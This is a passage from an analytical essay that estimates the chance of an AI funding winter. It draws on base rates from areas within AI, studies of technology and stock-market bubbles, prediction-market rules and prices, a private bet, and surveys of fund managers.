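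Winters would come further apart if they depended on a generation's memory. People who lost money or careers in one bust would stay careful until they retired, and their successors would repeat the mistake. This predicts gaps of perhaps 25 to 40 years, and some evidence from share prices fits. 张 reports in *人工智能70年* (roughly "Seventy years of artificial intelligence") on a Deutsche Bank study that ties peaks in American share valuations to waves of technology in 1899, 1929, 1966, 2000 and 2026. The gaps are 30, 37, 34 and 26 years, which is far more regular than anything in the history of AI. But the study, from August 2026, named 2026 as a peak before share prices had fallen, and the peaks don't coincide with either of the standard winters. The explanation also fails for the only interval between AI winters. In 1984 the researchers on the "Dark Ages" panel remembered the cuts of the 1970s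 well enough to warn about them in public, and a winter still began three years later.

The length of a cycle can also vary even when its cause is known. *Toward a new AI winter?* models a technology whose supply, demand and investment affect one another. If investment responds weakly to sales, the market settles down. If the response is above a threshold, the market swings between boom and bust indefinitely at regular intervals. The authors then link ten technologies, so that growth in one enlarges the market for its neighbours. With strong enough links or investment, the booms and busts become chaotic. Two runs that start almost identically soon diverge, so the date of one bust can't be used to predict the date of the next. The authors chose the parameters to illustrate these patterns and did not fit them to AI, so the model gives no forecast in years.

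AI's history resembles the connected case more than the single one. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) argues that the field is a collection of technologies, each with its own hype cycle, and that some have been through the cycle several times. In its survey of sixteen published illustrations of AI's history, none showed a boom in software agents or in the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by machines. Intervals measured from histories that omit cycles would be unreliable. Even in a complete list, overlapping cycles can hide regular timing. When many independent cycles of different lengths run at once, the combined sequence of busts approaches a Poisson process, even if each cycle is perfectly regular. Busts across the whole field would then occur at an almost constant average rate.

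## Using larger samples of comparable booms

Even if winters begin at a roughly constant rate, two cases give a poor estimate of that rate. A wider reference class adds cases, but only by including booms that resemble AI's less closely. The extra cases reduce the error that comes from chance but not the error that comes from comparing unlike things. Chance is the bigger problem with two cases, but the mismatch has overtaken it by the time there are forty cases that aren't quite AI winters.

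Usable figures exist for areas within AI, other technologies, and industries whose share prices have surged. They measure different things, so they apply to different definitions of a winter.

### Areas within AI

动察Beating's study of 914 AI companies, republished by 虎嗅网, divides AI's history into fifteen waves, from expert systems to today's large models. 动察Beating searched industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, registers of dead companies and research reports for the important companies in each wave. It traced each company's funding, valuations and fate, recording 1,742 funding or valuation events, and totaled the funding by area and year in 2025 dollars.

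Funding fell by more than half in 14 (17%) of the 84 cases where an area's total could be compared with the previous year's. Some areas also stayed down. Business automation software raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a fall of 86%. On the same measure, computer vision fell 67% from its 2020 peak and medical AI fell 75% from its 2021 peak. These three areas would roughly meet the working definition of a winter if it applied to a single area.

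Investors moved the money to other parts of AI, and sometimes they moved it back. Funding for AI chips rose from $0.9 billion in 2023 to $15.4 billion in 2026, and funding for AI drug discovery rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion. The companies that gained from a recovery were often not the ones that had suffered in the slump. Between 2016 and 2021, 35 self-driving companies raised money, and Cruise raised the most, 23% of the total. Cruise lost more than $10 billion overall and did not survive as an independent company. Between 2024 and 2026, Waymo raised 68% of self-driving funding.

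The 17% is a rough figure. The compilers picked companies that had become notable, so they probably missed many small ones. Their $11.1 billion for self-driving in 2021 is about a fifth below the more than $12 billion that Grunewald cites for the same year, once both are in 2025 dollars. They also chose the boundaries between areas. Narrower areas would produce more halvings, because one large funding round can double a small area's total in one year and make the next year look like a collapse. The falls of 67% to 86% are measured from each area's best year, which makes any uneven series look worse. The 84 comparisons across fifteen waves average fewer than six per wave, so most of the evidence must come from short stretches of each area's life.

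Even a perfect figure for individual areas of AI would not be the rate for the whole field, because areas rarely fall together. At 17% a year, a single area would have a 60% chance of its funding halving within five years. Suppose AI consisted of ten areas of equal size, each with an independent one-in-six chance of losing exactly half its funding in a given year. Total funding would halve only if all ten fell at once, and the chance of that is about one in 60 million. The true figure is far higher, because some events, such as a rise in interest rates, hit every area. Private investment in the field as a whole did not halve in any of the 12 yearly changes between 2013 and 2025. If the yearly risk had been 17%, a run like that would have had only an 11% chance.

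Having many areas of investment now protects total AI funding less than it used to. In 2021 investors spread their money over office automation, self-driving, medicine and chips. In the first eleven months of 2026, companies building frontier models raised almost seven times as much as self-driving, chips and drug discovery combined. If funding for frontier models halved and the other three areas held steady, the total would fall by 44%. A forecaster who expects other areas to make up for such a fall has to explain which of them would take in the $147 billion.

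The 17% figure is most useful to readers who count the collapse of a single line of research as a winter, as the inclusive counts do with machine translation. By that definition, AI has had several winters since 2020.

### Other technologies

Most lists of bubbles leave out booms that didn't turn out to be bubbles, just as identifying AI booms by the winters that ended them leaves out any boom that didn't end in one. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diet of champion racehorses. Knowing that the winners ate a lot of oats doesn't help explain why they won unless we also know what the losers ate.

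Goldfarb and Kirsch, who teach business at the University of Maryland, therefore started from innovations. They took 58 major ones that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from the literature on "long waves", a theory of decades-long economic cycles, and looked for a bubble in each. They call any large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust. It counts as a bubble only if many novice investors were arriving at the time and people were telling an identifiable story about the technology's future. They found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

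- nobody knows which businesses will make money from the technology;
- investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on it;
- a simple story aligns people's beliefs about it;
- novices are investing.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then applied these conditions to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and laparoscopic surgery. The conditions make a bubble more likely but do not guarantee one, and part of the book covers technologies that should have had bubbles under these conditions but did not.

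*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* tests 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and identifies bubbles in the parent companies' share prices in 73% of cases. That is close to the 75% that Laplace's rule gave for AI booms ending in a winter, but the agreement is a coincidence. The study counts a rapid rise and later decline in share prices as a bubble, even if research on the innovation continued undisturbed. Both samples also start from innovations that turned out to be important, so they leave out technologies that attracted money and then vanished, which are the cases most like a permanent winter.

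The study does give a reason why falling share prices might reduce funding. Parent companies typically sold new shares during the bubble, and they raised more when the bubble was bigger. That source of money is likely to shrink when the bubble ends.

Share prices can fall sharply without what most people would call a technology winter, as happened with the early telephone. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, who rebuilt the price series from old Boston newspapers, shares in the American Bell Telephone Company rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883. By the summer of 1884 they had fallen 49% to $150, perhaps because Bell was still defending its patents in court. The price recovered after the Supreme Court upheld the patents. Goldfarb and Kirsch do not settle whether this was a bubble.

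Arc lighting had a bubble and a long setback in Britain but neither in the United States. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879, and wealthy local investors financed his company privately. In London, where small investors could easily trade shares on credit, companies licensed to use his system became part of a bubble in the spring of 1882. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that Parliament, under pressure from gas companies, responded to the crash with a law that slowed the adoption of electric light, and that London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit. This suggests that a forecaster should consider who holds the shares as well as the technology. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave ordinary investors their first pure play on frontier models.

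Spotting a bubble is also easier than predicting when it will end. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, an interview published when the book came out in 2019, Goldfarb said a bubble was "certainly" forming in machine learning and gave self-driving cars as an example. Investment in self-driving did collapse after 2021, but investment in AI as a whole recovered and reached new records.

Grunewald drew on other technologies too. Besides the AI figure that later revisions erased, he listed three precedents for a large fall:

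| Case | What fell | Period | Fall | At least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | Investment | 2011 to 2013 | 24% | No |
| Cryptocurrency | Venture and private investment | 2018 to 2019 | 48% | No |
| British railways | Share prices | 1845 to 1850 | about 60% | Yes, but in shares |

None of the three meets his 50% test for a winter. The crypto figure misses by two percentage points, much less than the revisions Quid has made to its AI data. The period it covers also ends before the 2021 crypto boom and the crash that followed. The railway figure belongs with measures of share prices, and Grunewald notes that the railways permanently changed Britain.

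The solar and crypto cases match the working definition most closely, because they are defined by investment in a field. But they cannot be used to estimate a base rate, since Grunewald chose them because investment fell, and there is no matching list of fields where investment boomed and did not fall.

### Surges in share prices

Share prices offer the largest samples, since stock exchanges have kept records for well over a century. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested the economist Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can identify bubbles in advance. They sorted American shares into 48 industries and looked for every "run-up" between 1928 and 2012, defined as a two-year return of at least 100% that also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. A further condition on five-year returns excluded industries that were merely recovering from a slump. They counted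 a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the run-up was first visible.

They found 40 run-ups, and 21 of them (53%) ended in a crash. In an average two-year period, the chance of a crash in an American industry was 14%. They repeated the test on shares outside the United States from 1987 to 2012 and found 107 run-ups, of which 53 crashed. Larger rises carried more risk:

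| Minimum rise over two years | American run-ups | Share that crashed | International run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

The 95% interval for the crash rate would run from 37% to 68% if the 40 American cases were independent, but they are not. Four of the industries surged together before 1929 and several more did in the dot-com boom, and the 21 crashes fall into only about eight periods. The cases still provide more evidence than the list of AI winters, but less than 40 independent cases would.

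Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the average industry matched the market, because those that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Even the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking, about six months after the run-up first became visible. Computer software shares surged in 1978 and 1992 without crashing in the next two years, then surged in 1999 and fell 60%.

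Crashes were more likely when prices had become more volatile during the run-up, when companies had issued many new shares, when the rise had accelerated, and when young companies' shares had risen faster than those of old ones. Sales growth did not help predict crashes in the American data, but it had some predictive value abroad. This matters for AI because people who defend AI share prices often point to the companies' revenue.

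Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the American sample to 2024 and ran the same test on data from 1871 to 1938. The average result was almost identical, with prices levelling off after a boom. Both studies find that crashes are more common after booms, but Goetzmann and colleagues attribute this to volatility, which also makes large gains more likely. Greenwood and colleagues had found that further large gains became less likely after the steepest rises, and that allowing for volatility lowered the extra crash risk only a little. This disagreement matters more for deciding whether to sell than for estimating the chance of a crash, which both studies find is higher after a boom.

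The danger looks smaller for whole markets. Goetzmann, a Yale economist and lead author of the 2026 study, had earlier examined national stock markets that doubled in real terms within a year. These markets had a 6.9% chance of halving over the next year and a 17.2% chance over the next five. A national market contains many industries that offset one another, as areas of AI do.

By December 2026 the more pressing question was what happens after a fall. Goetzmann and colleagues count 47 months since 1792 in which American share prices had dropped by at least 30% over the previous year. One year later, prices had fallen by another 30% in 13 of these cases and recovered completely in 7. Five years later, they had fallen by another 30% in 6 cases and recovered completely in 21. The periods overlap, so the 47 months represent only a handful of separate events, and they warn that the United States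 is an unusually successful market. Still, the pattern suggests that a steep fall in shares is a poor sign for the next year and a much weaker one for the next five.

These results apply to a winter defined by share prices. They do not transfer directly to AI, partly because AI is not one of the 48 industries and its companies are spread over chips, hardware and software. Nvidia's fall in autumn 2026 exceeds the 40% line, but Nvidia is one company. More importantly, crashes in an industry's shares are much more common than lasting collapses in its funding.

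### A wider class as a prior

The Jeffreys prior assumes almost nothing about how often winters occur. A forecaster can replace it with a prior taken from a wider class, and then let the two AI winters adjust it. The easiest way is to express the class as a number of imaginary winters, a, in a number of imaginary years, b. With k real winters in T exposure years, the chance of at least one onset in the next t years becomes

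P = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + k)

The Jeffreys version sets a to 0.5 and b to zero. National stock markets that doubled are a convenient example because Goetzmann used a 50% fall and a five-year horizon, as the AI forecast does. The exposure is the 39 boom years, since every market in this class had just boomed.

1. A 17.2% chance over five years corresponds to a yearly rate of −ln(1 − 0.172)/5, or 3.8%.
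2. At that rate, one event takes about 26.5 years on average. Giving the class the weight of a single winter therefore means setting a to 1 and b to 26.5.
3. Adding the real record gives 3 winters in 65.5 years.
4. The chance of an onset within five years is 1 − (65.5/70.5)^3, or 20%.

The same 39 boom years gave an estimate of 26% without the wider class. Including it narrows the 95% interval from 5–56% to 5–42%, because the imaginary quiet years make very high rates less plausible.

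Giving Goetzmann's sample the weight of one winter is a judgement. The sample contains far more than one case, but none is about AI, and if each counted fully, they would far outweigh the only two AI cases. The next table repeats the calculation for three classes, weighting each as one winter and then as five.

| Class used as the prior | Years per event | Five-year chance, weight of one | Five-year chance, weight of five |
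|---|---|---|---|
| National markets that doubled, then halved | 26.5 | 20% | 18% |
| Areas of AI whose funding halved in a year | 6 | 27% | 39% |
| American industries that crashed after a 100% run-up | 2.7 | 29% | 47% |

The estimate stays within six percentage points of 26% with a weight of one, whichever class the forecaster picks, but ranges from 18% to 47% with a weight of five, where the choice of class matters more than AI's own history. A weight of one is easier to defend. The figures in the last two rows are too high because they include every halving in one area and every 40% fall in shares as a winter for the whole field. The figure in the first row is probably too low, since a national market is less volatile than a single technology.

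The correction for share prices depends on how many crashes turn into lasting collapses in funding. If one industry crash in three did, a weight of one would give 26%, the same as using no wider class at all. If one in ten did, the same weight would give 20%. Nobody has counted how many do. Of the two best-known crashes that touched AI, the failure of the Lisp machine makers came with a winter and the dot-com crash did not.

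## Prediction markets and bets

Most people who bet on the end of the AI boom are betting on a share crash, not a lasting collapse in funding. Market prices are still useful, because traders take account of recent news that a count of past winters leaves out, and they lose money if they are wrong. But a forecaster who uses a market price needs to know which event it refers to and how close it is to a real probability.

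### From a price to a probability

On Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A No share does the reverse. Someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance values a Yes share at 20 cents, so they expect to profit by buying at 12 cents or selling at 30. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until it settles near the traders' combined estimate, so people read a price of 12 cents as an implied probability of 12%.

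Buyers and sellers face different prices. In early June 2026, Accrue's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, a page that tracks Polymarket, listed Yes at 23 cents and No at 78 cents. Together they cost $1.01, although the pair pays $1 whichever side wins. Buying No at 78 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 22 cents, so the listed odds of 22.5% were the midpoint between the buying and selling prices.

The gap grows when few people trade. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, Yes and No shares in the most likely valuation range cost 68.3 and 37.3 cents, or $1.056 together. The displayed 65.5% could therefore reflect any estimate from 62.7% to 68.3%, because a trader whose estimate fell inside that band would expect to lose money buying either share. A trading fee widens the band.

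Traders also give up interest while they wait for a market to resolve. Suppose a market has 13 months to run and everyone agrees that the event has a 2% chance. A No share will be worth 98 cents on average at the end, but 94 cents in a savings account at 4% a year would grow to the same amount. Nobody would pay more than 94 cents for No, so the Yes price could stay as high as 6%. With five years to run, it could stay near 20%. This can keep the prices of unlikely, distant events, such as a lasting AI winter, above the chances traders actually give them.

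Some traders also buy for reasons other than their estimate of the probability. An investor with a lot of AI shares might overpay for a Yes contract as insurance, because it would pay out when the shares fell.

The last distortion is that traders price the written rules that decide the outcome, not the headline question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, explains that a staff member settles disputes at the exchange Kalshi. Its rival Polymarket leaves them to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so each tries to vote with the majority, which usually means voting for the right answer.

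A question about an AI bubble is more prone to a disputed or wrong resolution than a question about an election, because nobody agrees on what a burst bubble is. More than $100 million went into Polymarket's questions on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that some news outlets called a suit and others did not, and the voters who settle disputed markets changed sides several times before deciding on No. Another market depended on a research institute's map of the war in Ukraine, and it resolved to Yes after the map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Such cases are rare among the thousand or so markets that Polymarket settles each month.

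### Polymarket's six conditions

Polymarket opened its main question on the subject on 19 November 2025. Under the rules in Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, it resolves to Yes if at least three of these events occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe":

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds chip makers' shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
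- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Someone acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, is $1.00 or less for five days in a row on an index run by the data company Silicon Data.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista Networks or Super Micro Computer, all suppliers of AI hardware, closes 50% below its all-time high.

Press reports of a downturn do not count unless three conditions hold.

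In *Is AI a bubble?*, Henrikh (2026) calls the difference between these rules and the headline a "definition gap". Henrikh argues that traders are pricing "three simultaneous catastrophes in one quarter", so a 10% price doesn't mean they see no bubble.

The gap exists, but the rules don't require three separate catastrophes. Three of the six conditions concern share prices, and they overlap heavily because SOXX holds Nvidia and several of the listed suppliers. One severe fall in chip shares could meet all three without any AI company failing.

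In mid-October 2022, Nvidia was about 66% below its peak, SOXX about 46% below, and TSMC and ASML each more than 50% below. Under these rules, those declines would have counted as the AI bubble bursting, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out.

One condition may already have been met when the market opened, because Super Micro's shares were then about 70% below their March 2024 peak. The rules do not specify whether a price that has been below the threshold for more than a year counts as an event that has "occurred". If it does, only two more conditions had to be met.

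The 90-day clause is also unclear. Henrikh reads it as any single 90-day window, but it literally refers to the 90 days around the end date, which for the end of 2026 would begin on 2 October. The fall in AI shares that autumn began on 6 October, so it lies inside the window on either reading.

### The price from May to October

Polymarket's price for the AI bubble bursting by the end of 2026 fell from 24% in mid-May to 12% by August. Henrikh found it at 10% on 23 September, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported 6% on 10 October, four days after Nvidia's peak.

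Much of that decline is due to the approaching end date. As less time remains for the event to happen, the price should fall even if traders think the daily risk is unchanged. The last column of the table shows what the price would have been if the daily risk had stayed at the level implied in mid-May.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Price with unchanged daily risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 24% | 24% |
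| Early June | 22.5% | 22% |
| August | 12% | about 15% |
| 23 September | 10% | 11% |
| 10 October | 6% | 9% |

Traders therefore became somewhat less worried, but by much less than a fall from 24% to 6% suggests. They did so even though South Korean shares crashed in June and July over weak demand for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

People traded less than $100,000 in this market between mid-May and August, while the price halved. A few confident traders could have caused that drop. Total trading since the market opened was about $2.9 million, which counts a share again each time someone resells it.

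Henrikh also found other websites quoting 14%, 16%, 24% and 34% in the same week that Polymarket's own page showed 10%, so a quoted price is of little use without its date and source.

Polymarket also offered a version ending on 30 June 2027, which stood at 21% on 23 September. Henrikh notes that this is more than double the 10% for the end of 2026 and concludes that the crowd's view is "not yet", but the later date gives the event nearly three times as long to happen. At a constant daily risk, a 10% chance by the end of 2026 would mean a 26% chance by the end of June. At 21%, traders thought a burst was less likely on any given day in 2027 than in late 2026.

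### How close the conditions came

The 6% price predates most of the fall in AI shares. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026) reported that by 19 November the shares were nearly 40% below their record close. Bomey reported that a day later they were 47.5% below, within three percentage points of Polymarket's threshold.

Chip shares as a group fell less. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, a standard measure, closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, reported that it passed 10,000 on 3 December and lost 6.4% the next day, which leaves it at roughly 9,400, or 29% below its October level. The index is only an approximate guide to SOXX, since similar holdings in different proportions can perform differently.

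| Condition | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia 50% below its peak | Not met, at about 43% below |
| SOXX 40% below its peak | Probably not met, with the chip index about 29% below |
| OpenAI or Anthropic bankrupt | Not met |
| OpenAI acquired | Not met |
| H100 rental at $1.00 or less | Unlikely, given the "runaway demand" for chips that Nvidia had just reported |
| A major supplier 50% below its peak | Arguably met since the market opened, by Super Micro |

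The market was closer to resolving Yes than the table suggests. Nvidia needed to fall about another 12% and the chip index about another 16%. Three more days of falls as steep as those on 4 December would have taken both past their thresholds, and almost four weeks remained. If Super Micro's earlier fall counted, the market would then have resolved that the AI bubble had burst, even though private investment in AI reached a record that year.

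### Looser questions on Manifold and at RAND

Manifold's users trade in play money, called mana, so they risk their reputation and not their savings. The site's questions on an AI bubble attract few traders. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* had 59 of them in March 2026, when the price was 25%. It resolves to Yes if either of two things happens within a three-month period in 2026:

- The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla) suffer a sustained fall of at least 20% from their peak valuations.
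- The Nasdaq 100 falls at least 15%, and major financial media explicitly attribute the fall to an AI bubble bursting.

The Nasdaq 100's fall passed 15% in November. Whether that resolves the question to Yes depends on how journalists described the fall. Bomey wrote that the AI boom had "veered closer to bust", which falls short of saying the bubble had burst, and did not blame AI alone. In March one automated trader put the chance at about 33%, arguing that the press would probably blame AI for any large fall in technology shares.

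One order on this market was for 15,000 mana of Yes shares at 15%, roughly twice the total trading volume at the time. An order that large can keep the price from falling below 15% whatever other traders believe.

The price was higher, at 39% in April 2026, on Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, which allows a year longer. A Yes requires either that three leading AI shares stay at least 30% below their peaks for three months or that venture funding and valuations decline for two quarters in a row. At least three major news outlets must also describe the downturn as an "AI crash" or something equivalent. The question's creator specified the minimum lengths after one trader was nervous about betting No, because the original wording might have counted a brief scare such as the fall in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Since Nvidia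 was only 14.5% below its record at the end of October 2026, the autumn fall can't satisfy the three-month rule before early 2027.

The funding route comes closer to a winter than anything in Polymarket's list, but it sets no minimum size for the decline. AI funding varies so much from quarter to quarter that the two quarters after a record round could easily qualify if headlines weren't also required.

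A quite different question, Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, stood at 24% in September 2025. It covers government policies, agreements among developers, destruction of resources, and anything else that people do specifically to halt AI development. To count, such action has to coincide with an apparent pause of at least 12 months in the growth of AI capabilities, beginning by the end of 2030. The creator warned that the decision would be subjective, and answered several hypothetical cases:

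- If some leading laboratories pause but the best systems keep improving, the answer is No.
- If only some pause and the best systems stop improving anyway, the answer is Yes.
- If one country's rules slow its own companies while progress continues elsewhere, the answer is No.
- If China invades Taiwan partly to slow American AI, and the loss of Taiwanese chip factories stops progress, the answer depends on how deliberate that effect was.

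This question could resolve to Yes without any fall in funding, for instance if governments agreed to freeze capabilities while companies kept spending on applications. It could also resolve to No during a deep winter that nobody intended. One trader thought a deliberate winter would be great and bet on No "as insurance", to get some mana if it did not happen. Such a bet lowers the price for reasons other than doubt about the event.

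The 24% also predates the public debate of autumn 2026. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Henrikh reports that the chip index fell 5.9% in a single session. By 10 October, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training before the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St. A pause of a few weeks at one company would be much smaller and shorter than a year-long worldwide plateau.

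The loosest rule appeared in *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question someone proposed to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme at the American research organisation RAND. It defined a burst as a fall of 30% or more in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." The page lists Yes and No at 50% each, but those are starting values, not forecasts.

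The proposed start date was 7 March 2025. By 4 April, after the American tariff announcement, Nvidia had closed about 37% below its January peak. If Nvidia's share price were the only test, the bubble would have counted as burst within a month. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until two weeks after the midterms, so half of the named evidence would have been missing.

Between 2018 and 2025, Nvidia's shares fell at least 30% from a peak four times, and at least 50% twice. Lowering a question's threshold from 50% to 30% therefore roughly doubles how often it is met. No AI winter accompanied any of the four falls. The proposal also noted that people might not recognise a burst bubble for 6 to 12 months, and a question that ends on election day can't allow for that delay.

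### A bet on revenue

In 2025 two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Marcus agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not and Marcus would pay $25,000 if it did. The implied probability is the share of the total stakes that the person betting on the event puts up:

5,000 / (5,000 + 25,000) = 16.7%

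Neither man thought the chance of a crash was 16.7%. Remmelt thought he had roughly a one in four chance of winning, and Marcus put it at about 4%. At 25%, Remmelt's expected profit was $2,500 (a quarter of $25,000 minus three-quarters of $5,000). At 4%, Marcus's was $3,800. Any odds between 4% and 25% would have looked profitable to both, so the 16.7% shows where they settled within that range and is little evidence of the actual chance of a crash.

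Remmelt also had a reason to accept worse odds, because he wanted the money most if a crash came. He planned to spend the winnings on organising communities to resist the weakened AI companies. Marcus described himself as an experienced trader looking for a profit, which he would probably donate.

A crash means that at least two of these three conditions hold:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
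- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

None had come close by December 2026, and Marcus had almost certainly won. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, according to Polymarket. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its yearly revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, had passed $5 billion. Henrikh reports that Nvidia's data-centre business earned $89.0 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so it would have to shrink by more than 90%. Nvidia's total revenue rose to $115.8 billion the next quarter, EconoTimes reported on the day the shares fell to within three points of a 50% loss.

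Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 because AI companies were spending too much on data centres for products that competitors could copy. But he thought the crash would most plausibly hit investment while subscription revenue mostly held up, and in that case he would lose the bet even if the crash came on time. Marcus expected users to keep paying for steadily improving products, and thought that if he lost, it would mainly be because of something unusual, such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies.

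The two men said they chose revenue because it is public and verifiable, and because many other measures can move for reasons unrelated to a crash. Revenue avoids the false alarms of share prices, but it can keep growing for a while after investors stop funding new companies, since customers keep using existing products. A winter that began in October 2026 would not have shown up in these figures by the end of the year.

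### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Polymarket's traders have a decent record on Nvidia itself. Thoelcke (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop*, reports that they predicted the direction of the shares correctly nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of markets, but missed the fall in October. Predicting direction is a weaker test than estimating probability. The 6% price would be accurate if about six in every hundred such events happened, and one market's outcome is not enough to check that.

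The best evidence on AI questions comes from Metaculus, whose forecast of an "AI winter index" was fairly close to the actual value. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts there on AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. The combined forecasts scored 0.70 on average, where zero means doing no better than treating every possible value as equally likely. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before the answer was known. Still, scores did not improve with more forecasters or a shorter wait for the answer.

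The direction of the errors matters more for winters. AI systems improved faster on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, than forecasters expected, but computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Economic measures were also slightly below the forecasts, though the gap was small enough to be chance. Forecasters thus underestimated the technology but overestimated the activity around it, which is what falls in a winter. However, most of these answers came in before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and activity has since grown enormously.

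Earlier Metaculus forecasts had a similar weakness. On 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date, the forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. Under those probabilities, a result that low would have had a 2.5% chance if the questions were independent, but AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together, so the true chance was higher. On 16 questions with numerical answers, the answer should have fallen in the middle half of the forecast range about eight times, but it did so twice, with misses in both directions. The forecasters were overconfident, which suggests some caution about a very low price on an AI crash.

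None of this tests forecasts of winters directly, since no platform existed during either of the standard ones.

### What the prices refer to

Astral Codex Ten lists "Will the AI bubble pop?" among the important questions that prediction markets mostly fail to address, because such questions are slow or hard to settle. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. A market on whether a winter will occur, under the working definition, would lock up traders' money until 2029 and then depend on figures that compilers keep revising. Few people would trade it, and its price would be too high, as with any unlikely and distant event.

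The available questions end sooner and use figures that anyone can look up the same day. In the table, only Manifold's question about a bubble bursting before 2028 mentions AI funding, and funding is only one of the two ways it can resolve Yes.

| Question | What has to happen | End date | Price and its date | Requires a lasting fall in AI funding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, bubble burst | Three of six events, three of them about share prices | 31 December 2026 | 6%, 10 October 2026 | No |
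| Polymarket, bubble burst | The same | 30 June 2027 | 21%, 23 September 2026 | No |
| Manifold, bubble pops in 2026 | Technology shares fall 15–20% | 31 December 2026 | 25%, March 2026 | No |
| Manifold, bubble pops before 2028 | Three AI shares fall 30% for three months, or venture funding falls for two quarters, and the press calls it a crash | End of 2027 | 39%, April 2026 | No, but a two-quarter fall can count |
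| Manifold, deliberate winter | People act to halt AI, and capabilities stall for a year | End of 2030 | 24%, September 2025 | No |
| Remmelt and Marcus | Revenue collapses at two of three AI companies | End of 2026 | 16.7%, 2025 | No |
| RAND, proposed question | AI shares fall 30% | November 2026 | No forecasts | No |

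## Surveys and published forecasts

Unlike market prices, surveys and written forecasts often include long explanations of why people are worried about an AI winter, but they rarely include an estimate of its probability.

### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveys professional investors every month about their holdings and concerns. It ran the November 2026 survey from 6 to 12 November, a month after AI shares began to fall. The 169 managers who took part managed $461 billion in total, according to Eastmoney's Chinese news report *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). A record 38% thought companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected an AI "hyperscaler" to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to John's Reuters report *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026). Hyperscalers are the companies that run the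 largest data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

The 38% is probably a net figure, as Stringham (2026) presents it in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*. A net figure here is the share of managers who thought companies were investing too much minus the share who thought they were investing too little. Net 38% could mean, for example, that 50% said too much and 12% said too little, in which case the share worried about overinvestment would be well above 38%.

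This worry had been growing for a year before the shares fell. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, a net 20% of managers said companies were overinvesting, the first such result since August 2005 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *For the first time in 20 years*). By February 2026 the figure was 35%, then a record (Henderson, 2026, *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High*, Bloomberg). Investors who sold in November 2025 because of the survey would have missed Nvidia's record price eleven months later.

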